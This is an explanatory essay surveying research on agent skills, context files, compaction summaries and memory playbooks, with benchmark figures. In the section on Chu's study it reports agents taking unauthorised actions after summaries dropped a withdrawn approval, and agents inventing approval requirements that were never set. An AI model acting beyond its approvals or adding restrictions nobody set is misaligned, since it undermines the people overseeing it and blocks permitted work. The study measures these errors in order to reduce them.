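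On average, the skills made almost no difference. Judging by the percentages, 64 of the 187 tasks came from documents. The acting model solved 15 of those without a skill and about 14 to 16 on average with one.

Zhou and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by drawing 187 tasks at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, and recalculating each score 2,000 times. This gave a margin of about 5 percentage points either way for a score over all 187 tasks. For the document tasks alone, the margin for a single score near 23% is about 10 points:

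$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.234 \times 0.766}{64}} \approx 0.10$$

Averaging over six writers removes some of the noise, but not the noise from having only 64 tasks. The experiment therefore cannot rank the methods on documents and could have missed a real benefit or harm of several points.

Individual combinations varied more. The acting model solved 20 of the 64 document tasks with skills that GPT-5 wrote using EvoSkill, and 9 with skills that MiniMax-M2.7 wrote using SkillNet. Some of that spread is due to chance, since there were thirty combinations, but the choice of writer may also matter.

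### What the benchmark's design allows it to show

Before its main experiment, SkillGenBench had a strong model such as GPT-5 attempt each candidate task, first without the source and then with all of it. It sent a task back for revision if the model passed at least 20% of the time without the source, or at least 50% with it. The first filter is sensible, because a model doesn't need a skill for a task it can already do. The second removes tasks on which pasting in the full text works well, so the results are of little use to a company whose agent already handles most requests when given its full policy. The main comparison also never puts the full document in the acting model's prompt, so it does not measure whether a skill is better or worse than its source.

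A further check required each task to be solvable with some skill. The researchers generated a reference skill, tested it and used the results to refine it. If the task still failed, they revised the task. A model could therefore complete every task that passed the check using a written skill, so the written form was not the obstacle.

It does not show that a writer could have produced such a skill from the document alone. The reference skills improved through feedback from the test cases, a second source of information that the five methods never received. The loss argument does not limit how much this feedback can add. If a stronger model than MiniMax-M2.5 ran this check, the acting model might also have failed some tasks even with the reference skill.

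For documents about a field of knowledge, 44% of failures were errors about a state or a rule, and 37% were errors in a number or formula. For documents about code, 85% were mismatches with a required interface or format. These categories are consistent with dropped exceptions and blurred thresholds, but they describe the agent's final answer, so a wrong number could mean that the skill omitted the correct one or that the acting model miscalculated. Scoring the same failures again with the reference skills would help to separate the two.

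In one repository task, the agent has to report the number of words on each page of a PDF. It needs to use a particular function of the software library, because splitting the text at spaces gives a different count. The instruction "count the words on each page" in a skill would be accurate but omit this detail, and so lead to the wrong answer.

A skill's text is a poor guide to how much the skill helps. The researchers also scored each skill with automatic checks, including one for whether it preserved the task's strict rules. Skills from SkillSeekers scored lowest on this check, at 15.1 out of 100, although agents using them had the highest average pass rates. Skills from SkillCreator scored highest, at 38.1, but agents using them did slightly worse than agents with no skill. The checks rely on certain features of the wording, so they may miss rules stated in another way.

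The benchmark also provides some evidence that choosing what to include before the task is known can make skills less useful. With two of the writer models, the researchers compared skills written for a known repository task with general skill libraries written beforehand. The general libraries did worse overall, and in some cases worse than no skill at all. Larger budgets for writing stopped helping somewhere between 24,000 and 64,000 tokens, so more room for detail did not solve the problem.

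### Summaries that accompany their source

Programmers often give a coding agent a summary of a repository along with the repository itself. The summary is usually a context file, such as AGENTS.md, that describes the repository and how to work in it. The agent reads this file at the start and can still open all the code, so no information is lost. But a file written purely from the repository also adds no information, since $I(A;R \mid D) = 0$. It can help only by making the repository easier to use.

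Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found no such benefit. They tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular repositories and 138 from lesser-known ones whose developers had written context files:

| Comparison | Average change in tasks solved | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written file against none, popular repositories | −0.5 points | 0.87 |
| Model-written file against none, lesser-known repositories | −2 points | 0.37 |
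| Developers' file against none, lesser-known repositories | +2.4 points | 0.21 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the files had no effect. None of these results comes near the usual threshold of 0.05, except that the developers' files beat the model-written ones with a p-value of 0.038. That is weak evidence when a study makes four such comparisons. It is plausible that the developers' files are better, because developers know things about a project that can't be learned from its code. Model-written files raised the average cost per task by 20% to 23%.

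The files changed how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it was not mentioned. The files also led agents to run more tests and read more code. Most of the model-written files included an overview of the repository, but the overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Files written by stronger models were no better overall. They raised the success of two weaker agents by 2% on the popular repositories and lowered it by 3% on the others.

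Although the model still had access to the source in both cases, the requirement lists that helped GPT-5.1 on CL-bench were about the task at hand, while a context file has to serve every task in the repository. This difference may explain why the results differed, though repairing code and answering questions about a manual are hard to compare.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested developers' context files with two agents on 17 tasks from three repositories. Each agent worked with no file, with the full file in its prompt, or with a set of topic pages that it could open as needed. Claude Code passed 24, 25 and 25 of 45 runs respectively, and Codex passed 30, 29 and 27 of 51. With so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting a true effect of 30 points. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take at least 120 tasks.

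Khatri's account of the failures is more informative than the pass rates. One task required code that renewed a login token before it expired, but Codex wrote code that retried after a request failed. In another, Codex correctly identified which inputs to reject but connected the check incorrectly. No fact about the repository would have prevented these errors, so even a perfect summary would not have helped.

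One context file did contain a fact that was slow to discover, a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it in the prompt, and the average attempt fell from 45 minutes to 34. The comparison covered only a few tasks, so this too could be chance.

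## What is lost when summaries are summarised again

The coding agents that read a context file could still open the repository it described. Many agents, however, lose access to the source and have to continue from a summary. When a long task fills the context window, the program running the agent can have the model summarise its work so far, then delete most of the history and let the model continue from the summary. This is called compaction. The next time the window fills, the model writes a new summary from the old one and whatever has happened since.

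Let $h_g$ be the record of stretch $g$ of the work and $R_g$ the summary written after it. In a chain of summaries,

$$R_g = f(R_{g-1}, h_g)$$

whereas a writer who still has the whole record produces

$$R_g = f(h_1, h_2, \ldots, h_g)$$

The two summaries can be equally long, but if $R_{g-1}$ leaves out a detail from the earlier stretches, no later writer in the chain can recover it.

Suppose the shop has no written policy, and each day a new agent watches how the staff handle returns and leaves a note for the next agent. On Monday the staff give store credit for working refurbished headphones that cost $80. The agent writes, "Give store credit for headphones." On Tuesday the staff refund a new pair at the same price. The second agent can tell that the note is wrong, but not that Monday's pair was refurbished. Anyone with the records from both days could notice the difference.

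### An experiment with hidden rules

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this kind of loss in 56 small text-based worlds. On each turn, an agent reads a screen, replies with up to five short actions and sees the result. It continues until it reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that ends the attempt. Liu calls each attempt a life and scores it by the highest of five marks the agent reaches, the fifth being the goal. The layout and the winning sequence of actions change from one life to the next, but the rules don't, so only rules are worth passing on.

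In one world the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The agent has to discover these rules:

- Two of the lamps show how to set the dials, by being off, dim, bright or blinking.
- One button starts a timed operation and earns the first mark.
- The other button completes the operation, but only if the dials match the lamps and the agent has made one other move in between.
- If the agent has not completed the operation three moves after starting it, everything stops.
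- Four completions light all the marks.

Suppose an agent starts the operation, turns a dial to the wrong setting and presses the second button, and its life ends one move later. It might then write a note warning against touching the dials. The next agent leaves the dials alone. They happen to match the lamps, but the agent presses the second button too soon, fails and adds to the notes that this button does nothing. Both conclusions are false. Correcting them would require comparing the lamps, dials and moves of both lives, which the notes don't include.

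For each world, the designer wrote a note of at most 300 characters that states all the rules. The reference model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reached the goal in 95.8% of its lives with this note and 0.6% without any note. Liu chose the worlds partly for this contrast, requiring the model to reach the goal in at least eight of ten lives with the note and at most two of ten without. The results still show that the rules fit in 300 characters and that even a weak model can act on them. Wording also mattered, because several notes that stated every rule failed this test until Liu reworded them.

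### Six conditions

Liu compared two kinds of single life, Solo and Oracle, with four kinds of eight-life sequence:

| Condition | What the agent receives | What the writer of the note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | nothing | |
| Relay | a 300-character note | the previous note and one life |
| Compaction relay | a 300-character note | the previous note and the record of every life so far |
| Record relay | the record of every earlier life | |
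| Memory | its own complete history | |
| Oracle | the designer's note | |

A fresh agent plays each life in the three relays, while a single agent plays all eight in Memory. The table gives average scores out of five for lives 5 to 8 only. Its last column is the share of Memory's gain over Solo that did not appear in Relay.

| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
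| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

So the chain of notes lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent on its fourth life. For the other two, it only reached the level of a single agent's second or third life.

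The two remaining conditions help to locate the loss. With $M$, $F$, $C$ and $R$ as the scores for Memory, Record relay, Compaction relay and Relay,

$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

The terms on the right are the costs of changing the agent, of compressing the record once and of compressing it repeatedly. Liu measured all three on the ten worlds where each model's loss was largest:

| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly |
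|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

A new agent given the full record did about as well as one that had played every life, and slightly better when the model was GPT-6 Astra. Writing each note from the full record, under the same length limit, recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra.

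These percentages may be too high. Each world had only three Relay sequences, so some of the ten worlds were probably selected because their Relay runs went badly by chance, and almost any new set of runs on those worlds would look better. This problem does not arise across all 56 worlds, where the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or about 61%. The 95% interval for the 0.39 runs from 0.15 to 0.64, so repeated compression does seem to lower marks, but its share of the loss is uncertain.

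### What the notes contained

Each world has a list of five to eight facts, such as what ends a life or the order in which to act. To grade a note, Liu gave it to a separate model with one multiple-choice question per fact. The options included "the note does not say". On a set of mostly high-loss worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol stated 47% of the facts correctly in its later notes when it wrote them from the full record, compared with 24% in the ordinary chain. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 54% and 40%.

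Across all the worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's chain stated 30% of the facts after the first life and 50% after the fifth, and then stopped improving. Liu's explanation is that a chain preserves conclusions well but rarely reaches new ones. A correct fact was still correct in the next note 89% of the time, and a missing fact appeared in the next note 14% of the time. If $x_g$ is the share of facts that note $g$ states correctly, these rates imply roughly

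$$x_{g+1} = 0.89\,x_g + 0.14\,(1 - x_g)$$

Starting from 30%, this gives 48% after the fifth life and levels off at 56%, close to what Liu observed. It suggests that forgetting matters more than Liu's account implies. If a fact has an 89% chance of surviving each handover, it has only a 44% chance of surviving seven in a row. Without forgetting, the eighth note would contain about 76% of the facts instead of 53%. Some of the apparent forgetting may be grading error, since two grading models agreed on only 91% of judgements.

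Different instructions to the writer did not solve the problem. On GPT-6.1 Sol's ten worst worlds, the scores were:

| Instruction to the writer | Character limit | Score | Score with the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the inherited note | 300 | 1.98 | 1.65 |
| List what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 300 | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| List what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 600 | 1.95 | 2.48 |
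| Mark what was verified and record what is unexplained | 1,500 | 3.49 | 3.83 |

When the writer had access to the full record, the score was 3.47 with a 300-character limit. Raising the limit to 1,500 didn't improve that score, but in the ordinary chain it raised the score from 1.65 to 3.83. Liu suggests that a longer note has room for raw observations, which later agents can use to work out a rule. So 300 characters were enough for a writer who knew the rules, but a writer who didn't know them needed more space to preserve the evidence.

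This may also explain why summarised rules lack knowledge, which RuAG suggests was the fault in Alice & Bob. A writer may leave out a rule because it has not yet worked it out, even when there is plenty of space. In Liu's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.03 marks on the worlds that it could solve within two lives, but 1.01 on those that took more than four or that it never solved. The shop's written policy is more like the easy worlds, because page 31 states its rule outright, while the shop's thousand past decisions are more like the hard ones. A model that summarised those decisions in batches, each time from its last summary, could lose the evidence for the refurbished rule before recognising it.

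Much work on handovers concerns tasks whose goal the agent already knows. *Handoff Debt (2026)*, for instance, studied unfinished coding tasks that were handed over once. Structured notes helped most once the first agent had tested its work, because the next agent could not tell from the code alone what had failed.

### Rewriting the same material

Liu's agents gained new experience before each note, but rewriting can also do damage when the material stays the same. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. In these puzzles, the solver infers a rule from examples. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them. When the model processed all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds, but when it updated its lessons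 after each puzzle, it solved only ten of the 19 (52.6%) by the tenth round.

The model had already solved the chosen puzzles, so its score could only fall, but this was true of both methods and can't explain the gap between them. In a larger test of 33 puzzles, average accuracy over ten runs fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

A further experiment restricted what the model could do at each update:

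| Form of update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but never edit | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original attempts and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step, but these figures suggest that the influence of earlier lessons does more harm. Forbidding rewriting added 6.8 points, and then hiding the earlier lessons added another 20. A mistaken lesson can evidently affect the next one even if it is never rewritten.

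Details can also be lost simply because a summary grows too long. *Your Agents Are Aging Too (2026)* tracks one fact, that the user was loyal to a certain skincare brand, through a running summary written by GPT-6 Luna. In session 8 the fact appeared 40% of the way through the summary. By session 30 it had moved to 93%, because the summary had grown. Over the next five sessions each rewrite exceeded the word limit, so the program cut text from the end, and the brand disappeared.

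Wording can change too. *Memory Is a Derivation (2026)* found that memories became less accurate about when an event happened or how certain it was as they were repeatedly rewritten. In one case, a woman's plan to build an academy was rewritten as a statement that she was already building it. Similarly, a shop's proposal to extend returns to 45 days could be recorded as a rule before anyone had approved it.

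*What to Keep, What to Forget (2026)* argues that a system can recover a dropped detail if it keeps the raw text, but that errors compound if it keeps only summaries. Liu likewise recommends storing the full record outside the agent's prompt and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Storing the record takes few resources, but rereading it takes more. Suppose a task is divided into eight stretches of equal length. If each summary is written from the previous summary and the newest stretch, the writer reads eight stretches in total, plus the short summaries. If the writer rereads the whole record each time, the total is 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 stretches. In a long enough task, the record will outgrow the context window, and the writer will have to search it instead of rereading it all.

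### Context collapse and itemised playbooks

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a more sudden failure, which they call context collapse. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model rewrites all its notes after each task, on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. After step 60 the notes had 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. One rewrite later the notes had 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. This is a single case, so it shows that context collapse can happen but not how often it does.

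The researchers distinguish this from brevity bias, the tendency of methods that improve prompts automatically to settle on short, generic instructions. They cite work on software testing in which repeated revisions kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". This instruction is correct but contains nothing specific to the program being tested. In a shop's notes, the equivalent would be "Follow the returns policy carefully."

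Their remedy, ACE, stores knowledge as a playbook of separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. After an attempt, the model draws lessons from the record in one call and turns them into a few new entries in another. An ordinary program then adds these entries and merges near-duplicates. Since the model never rewrites the whole playbook, it cannot reduce 18,000 tokens to 122 in one step. ExpeL also edits a list item by item, but its prompt encourages short, general rules, while ACE encourages long and detailed ones.

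On AppWorld, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. Filling the context window with demonstrations gave 46.0%, and GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites and tests a prompt, gave 46.4%. In a separate comparison on the easier of the two test sets, the model scored 53.3% without ACE, 56.9% with a version that lacked incremental updates and 70.3% with the full method, so most of the gain came from updating its notes through small edits.

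The larger playbook raised the input per task from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000. But in a test with GPT-5.1, the provider had already cached 92% of ACE's input, which cut the input bill by 83%.

ACE also needs reliable feedback. On FiNER, a task of labelling items in financial documents, it raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3% when the correct answers were available during training. When it learned during the test, without those answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that some tasks need only a short instruction or a single rule.

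### Later criticism of ACE

A playbook that avoids collapse can instead keep growing. *DeepEdu-F (2026)* tracked 1,000 training steps on FiNER with a version of ACE that could only add entries. The playbook reached 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. Validation accuracy peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps and then fell to 6.85%, mostly because the agent stopped returning answers in the required form.

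*RIZZ* (Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble with Claude Haiku 4.5. On StreamBench, a stream of mixed tasks, ACE's playbook passed 130,000 tokens and the average score was 0.17, compared with 0.60 without memory. On another benchmark the playbook overflowed the model's context window. On τ-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, ACE scored slightly better than no memory, at 0.370 against 0.352. *RIZZ* promotes a rival method, and the ACE paper had already described a length limit that triggers pruning, with stable results on FiNER for limits from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The overflow is therefore a good reason to enforce a limit, but weak evidence against itemised edits.

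Bad entries are harder to prevent. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had ACE build three playbooks from the same AppWorld tasks, varying only the task order and the model's random choices. Qwen3.8-27B scored 78.4 without a playbook, and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the three. In another setting, where ACE's only feedback was whether each task had passed, the worst playbook lowered the score by 69.6 points.

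One group of rules in a harmful playbook required the agent to give a written answer whenever it finished a task. Many AppWorld tasks expect no answer, and the agent gave one on 69.0% of such tasks with these rules, compared with 37.5% without them. ACE had marked one of these rules as helpful 123 times and never as harmful, because it evaluated the rule only in attempts that included it.

Pham and colleagues instead included groups of rules at random in practice attempts and compared the attempts with and without each group. They kept the groups that helped, and used further practice tasks to choose among three playbooks or none. This raised the average score for ACE from 51.2 to 67.2. Choosing the best whole playbook, or none, was enough to reach 66.1, so most of the improvement came from testing the playbooks before using them.

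### Rules that the record never contained

The rule about written answers applied to all tasks something that was true of only some. A summary can also add a permission or prohibition that was not in the original. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for such errors in summaries that agents wrote for themselves during compaction. The agents worked on fictional record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks. For each task, a separate ledger listed which actions they could take freely, which needed approval and which were forbidden. After compaction, the agent continued with only its standing instructions and the summary.

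In one set of runs with two small open models, about 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's contained a restriction that the record did not support. False approvals appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because two AI readers checked only the summaries that a rule-based program had flagged as suspicious.

Even a rate of 1.3% could matter in a long task. If each summary independently had that chance of introducing a false approval, a run with 20 compactions would have a 23% chance of at least one. Chu tested only one compaction, so it is unknown whether such errors would persist through a chain of compactions.

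Some false approvals began as omissions. In one case, a man approved renaming a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later. The agent's summary left out the withdrawal, so the approval appeared still valid. Chu restarted the agent from this summary, and it renamed the folder in two of four runs, but it never did so after neutral text replaced the false sentence. Over two sets of such tests, replacing false approvals cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and agents that kept the full history took none. Chu decided to combine the two sets after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

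False restrictions had a less certain effect. In the test Chu planned in advance, agents with the original summary sought confirmation in 126 out of 148 runs. When Chu replaced the sentence stating the restriction, the number fell only to 119, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A follow-up found a somewhat larger drop, but it depended heavily on a few tasks. Many of these restrictions arose after an agent asked to publish to the wrong place and the system rejected the request. The summary then recorded the rejection as a general need for approval. Deleting that sentence still left the agent without the right destination. When Chu replaced it with the true permission, including the allowed destination, agents asked for confirmation in only 43 runs.

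Invented restrictions often began as guesses the agent made before the summary was written. In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent had speculated that the action might need approval, and the summary recorded this as a requirement. The standing instructions had encouraged such guesses with the sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a sentence saying that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request require it. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

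Unlike Liu's instructions to note writers, this sentence gave the agent a fact about its task, and it applied from the start of the work. It was also true of every task in the test. In a shop where staff expect some refunds to be approved first but have never written this down, the same sentence could lead an agent to issue those refunds without asking.

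## Rule sets that help: expert-written or tested in use

Chu's replacement sentence worked because Chu knew when actions in those tasks needed approval. The designer's notes in Liu's text worlds also drew on knowledge of the rules, and RuAG tested the rules it found by search against recorded games. By contrast, skills that models generated from documents made almost no difference on average. Larger experiments show how much expert knowledge and testing each contribute.

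### Skills written by experts

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills written by people help agents. The latest version has 87 tasks in eight fields, from natural science to office work, and most would take a specialist one to four hours. Contributors based the skills on public material or their own experience, and reviewers rejected any skill that gave away the answer to a particular task.

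Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. In one task, agents had to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. They passed 68.5% of the time with a skill that specified which probability distribution the US Geological Survey uses for floods and how to fit it. This distribution was probably already covered in the models' training data, in which case the skill helped by identifying it as the right one to use.

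The benchmark favours skills in two ways. Reviewers rejected tasks whose results did not differ between conditions, and the skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 on a quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The gain of 16.6 points therefore shows how much good skills can help on suitable tasks.

Even these skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some prescribed an elaborate method without stating when a simpler one would do. The five tasks with the longest skill documents gained only 0.7 points, while those with documents of below-median length gained about 20. Because five tasks is a small sample and the comparison is between different tasks, it does not show that shortening a skill would improve it.

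### Skills that agents write for themselves

On three of the combinations, Li, Liu and colleagues also tested skills that the agent wrote for itself. In one session the agent read the task's instructions, looked through its files and wrote a skill without solving the task. A new session then attempted the task with that skill. The pass rates were:

| Agent software and model | No skill | Self-written | Expert-written |
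|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The expert skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points, and the self-written ones lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5. The agent had no manual or policy to summarise, so this experiment tests whether a model can write down useful knowledge it already has. It doesn't show what a model loses when it condenses a document.

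The drop below the no-skill score is hard to explain. The researchers audited 12 runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, and 10 of them never opened or mentioned the self-written skill. An unread file should not lower a score by 11 points. Missing trials could explain at most one point of the drop for Codex and three for Gemini CLI. The audited runs came from tasks with extreme results, so other runs may have used the skills more.

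With Claude Code, writing the skill could use up time that the agent needed for the task. Mistakes in a skill also caused errors when the agent relied on it. In a task about a scanned object, the agent wrote in its skill that the measurements were in millimetres, then submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert's skill included a warning against this assumption. The task's wording may have contributed to the error, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the check to also accept answers based on millimetres.

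### A test in investment management

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) made the same three-way comparison within finance alone. Its 12 kinds of task include building a portfolio within set limits, estimating losses in a market crash and extracting figures from company filings. Across eight models, excluding a ninth that scored zero throughout, the mean score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.366 without skills, 0.528 with expert-written skills and 0.371 with skills the models wrote themselves.

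Here the agents opened their own skills in 97.7% of runs, so neglect cannot explain why those skills didn't help. The skills seem to have added little to what the models could already do, and they raised the median number of tokens per task from about 20,000 to 40,000.

The gain from expert skills came only partly from written guidance, because the packages also contained working programs. Agents without skills had neither these programs nor the other financial tools. To optimise a portfolio, an agent must pass a table of 900 numbers to a solver without changing any digits, which a tested program does far more reliably than a language model. Scores rose by 0.278 on portfolio tasks but by only 0.054 on analysing company accounts, and skills made no difference to extracting standard figures. Bek and colleagues suggest testing the documents and the tools separately. Without such a test, the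 result is weak evidence that expert skills would help a shop whose refund rules require no calculation.

### Skills revised after trials

A model can also write a skill, see how agents perform with it and revise it. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, start from a generic skill that contains no guidance specific to the task. An optimising agent then repeats this loop:

1. It has agents attempt training tasks with the current skill, and reads the records and test results.
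2. It works out why attempts failed and writes one or two revised skills. For each, it states the evidence, the change, the expected effect and a result that would prove it wrong.
3. A program scores each revision on a set of validation tasks.
4. A separate reviewing agent, which has not seen the optimiser's reasoning, rejects revisions that change nothing of substance, that agents never open or that are unusable as written.
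5. The optimiser picks the version to continue from, or stops. It can write at most four revisions per skill.

The researchers also used the loop to revise the optimiser's own instructions. After one change, the optimiser could select a revision that scored the same as the previous version only if the trial showed progress on the failure the revision was meant to fix.

They compared the result with several alternatives, including the method that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvolver*, had developed earlier. That method gives each draft to four new agents with different plans and revises it after comparing their successes and failures. GPT-6 Luna attempted 83 SkillsBench tasks five times each:

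| Skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written, without trials | 42.9% |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| Skill∞ with its original instructions | 55.9% |
| Expert-written | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ | 60.7% |

In these figures, any attempt with a positive score counts as a pass, so they may not be directly comparable with those of Li, Liu and colleagues.

The optimiser had unusually rich feedback because it could open the training tasks' automatic tests and reference solutions as well as the records. In one task, agents had to export the parts of a 3D scene, and every test attempt failed with the starting skill. The optimiser found a method for assigning each piece to a part in the reference solution and wrote it into a script. All five test attempts passed with the revised skill. Trial and error alone might not have revealed this decisive method.

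The test tasks were separate from the training tasks, but each had a training variant with the same structure and different data. A skill therefore only had to work on a task much like the one used to develop it, whereas the experts wrote for a whole class of problems. For the shop, the equivalent test would be to revise a rule using returns of refurbished headphones and then try it on refurbished laptops, but never on gifts.

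Skill∞'s lead over the expert skills is also small, at 4.3 points, or fewer than four tasks. Most of it comes from five mathematics tasks, on which Tao and colleagues report that Skill∞ scored 92% and the expert skills 40%. The expert skills did better in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science (67.1% against 57.1%) and finance (37.8% against 26.7%), so trials may be a poor substitute for specialist knowledge. The ranking can also change with the model and software. With Claude Opus 4.6, SkillEvolver beat the expert skills by 56.8% to 43.6%, but with GPT-6 Luna it came second to them.

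### Keeping a rule only if it helps

The same idea works for individual rules. Chung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InsightEmb*, tested rules for solving mathematics problems:

1. A model attempts each training problem five times.
2. Another model reads a group of these attempts and writes a set of general rules.
3. A program adds the rules to the prompt for each problem in the group, and the first model tries again.
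4. The program keeps the rule set only if the model now solves more of the problems than it did without the rules.

Unlike the counting in Hypotheses-to-Theories, this comparison is meant to avoid crediting a rule for answers the model would have got right without it. But the trial uses the same problems that produced the rules, so a rule set can pass by fitting only those problems. The model also attempts each problem only once with each rule set.

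Luck matters a great deal in small trials. Suppose the shop's agent handles a type of request correctly half the time, and a new rule has no effect. The shop runs ten trials with the rule and ten without. The chance that the agent does better with the useless rule is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\binom{20}{10}}{2^{20}}\right) \approx 0.41$$

where the fraction in brackets is the chance of a tie. If the shop instead demands at least four more successes with the rule, a useless one passes only 6% of the time. But a valuable rule, one that raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, would then fail the test about 59% of the time. Accepting good rules reliably while excluding useless ones takes many more trials.

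Even a tested rule can lower an agent's performance if the agent receives it at the wrong moment. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Qwen3-8B scored 31.0 out of 100 with no rules and 18.4 with rule sets retrieved by an ordinary embedding model. Chung and colleagues trained another embedding model on the trial results to favour rules that had helped with similar problems. With that model, the agent scored 31.7, barely better than with no rules. The benefit was clearer on ALFWorld's household tasks, where success rose from 52.9% without rules to 60.7% with the trained model.

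### Review without a new trial

Some methods check a rule against existing records. One is Execute-Distill-Verify, from *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Two different models attempt a task twice each, and a third compares the four records and proposes lessons. The first two models then vote on each lesson, which enters the store only if both approve. The verification step consists of this vote and does not include rerunning the task to see whether the lesson helps.

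The vote is meant to catch lessons that repeat an agent's own mistake. For example, an airline's policy forbids paying for a booking change with a travel certificate. An agent whose payment is rejected might wrongly blame the order of its steps and record a lesson to reorder them and try again.

In a set of lessons that people also judged, 80% were correct before the vote, compared with 96.5% of those that passed. Out of every 100 proposed lessons, the models kept about 66 correct ones and two wrong ones, and rejected 14 correct ones. As with counting, the rejected lessons could include correct rules about rare exceptions.

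Removing wrong lessons is worthwhile. The researchers picked retail tasks for which the search had retrieved a lesson known to be wrong, and ran them 60 times in each of three conditions. The agent succeeded in 40% of runs with the wrong lesson, 55% without it and 65% with a corrected version.

On new customer-service tasks, the full method raised the average pass rate from 76.4% without lessons to 85.1%. The vote contributed only part of this gain. In a separate test on retail tasks that the models had already seen, the vote raised the pass rate from 87.1% to 88.6%. If both models share a misunderstanding, they would approve the same wrong lesson.

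### Conditions of use

A rule that causes a mistake in one case may still be right in others. If "Refund any item returned within 30 days" leads to a $400 refund for a working refurbished laptop, the shop could rewrite the rule, or keep the wording and attach a condition: "Avoid if the item is refurbished." DiscernMem, a system built by Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026) in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, chooses between these repairs. It stores each rule with conditions for using and avoiding it, and the acting agent sees both.

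After a task $q$, the system runs the task twice more, once with only rule $m$ and once with no rules, and compares the scores:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q; m) - s(q; \varnothing)$$

If the difference is negative, a language model checks whether the situation met the rule's conditions for use. If it did not, the system leaves the rule itself unchanged, but if the model can identify a specific exception, the system adds it to the conditions for avoiding the rule. If the conditions were met, the model looks for a defect in the rule, such as a missing step, and proposes a correction. The system then tests the corrected rule on the current task and up to three earlier ones, including tasks on which the old rule had helped. It accepts the correction only if the score on every task is no worse, within a small tolerance, than with the old rule or with no rule.

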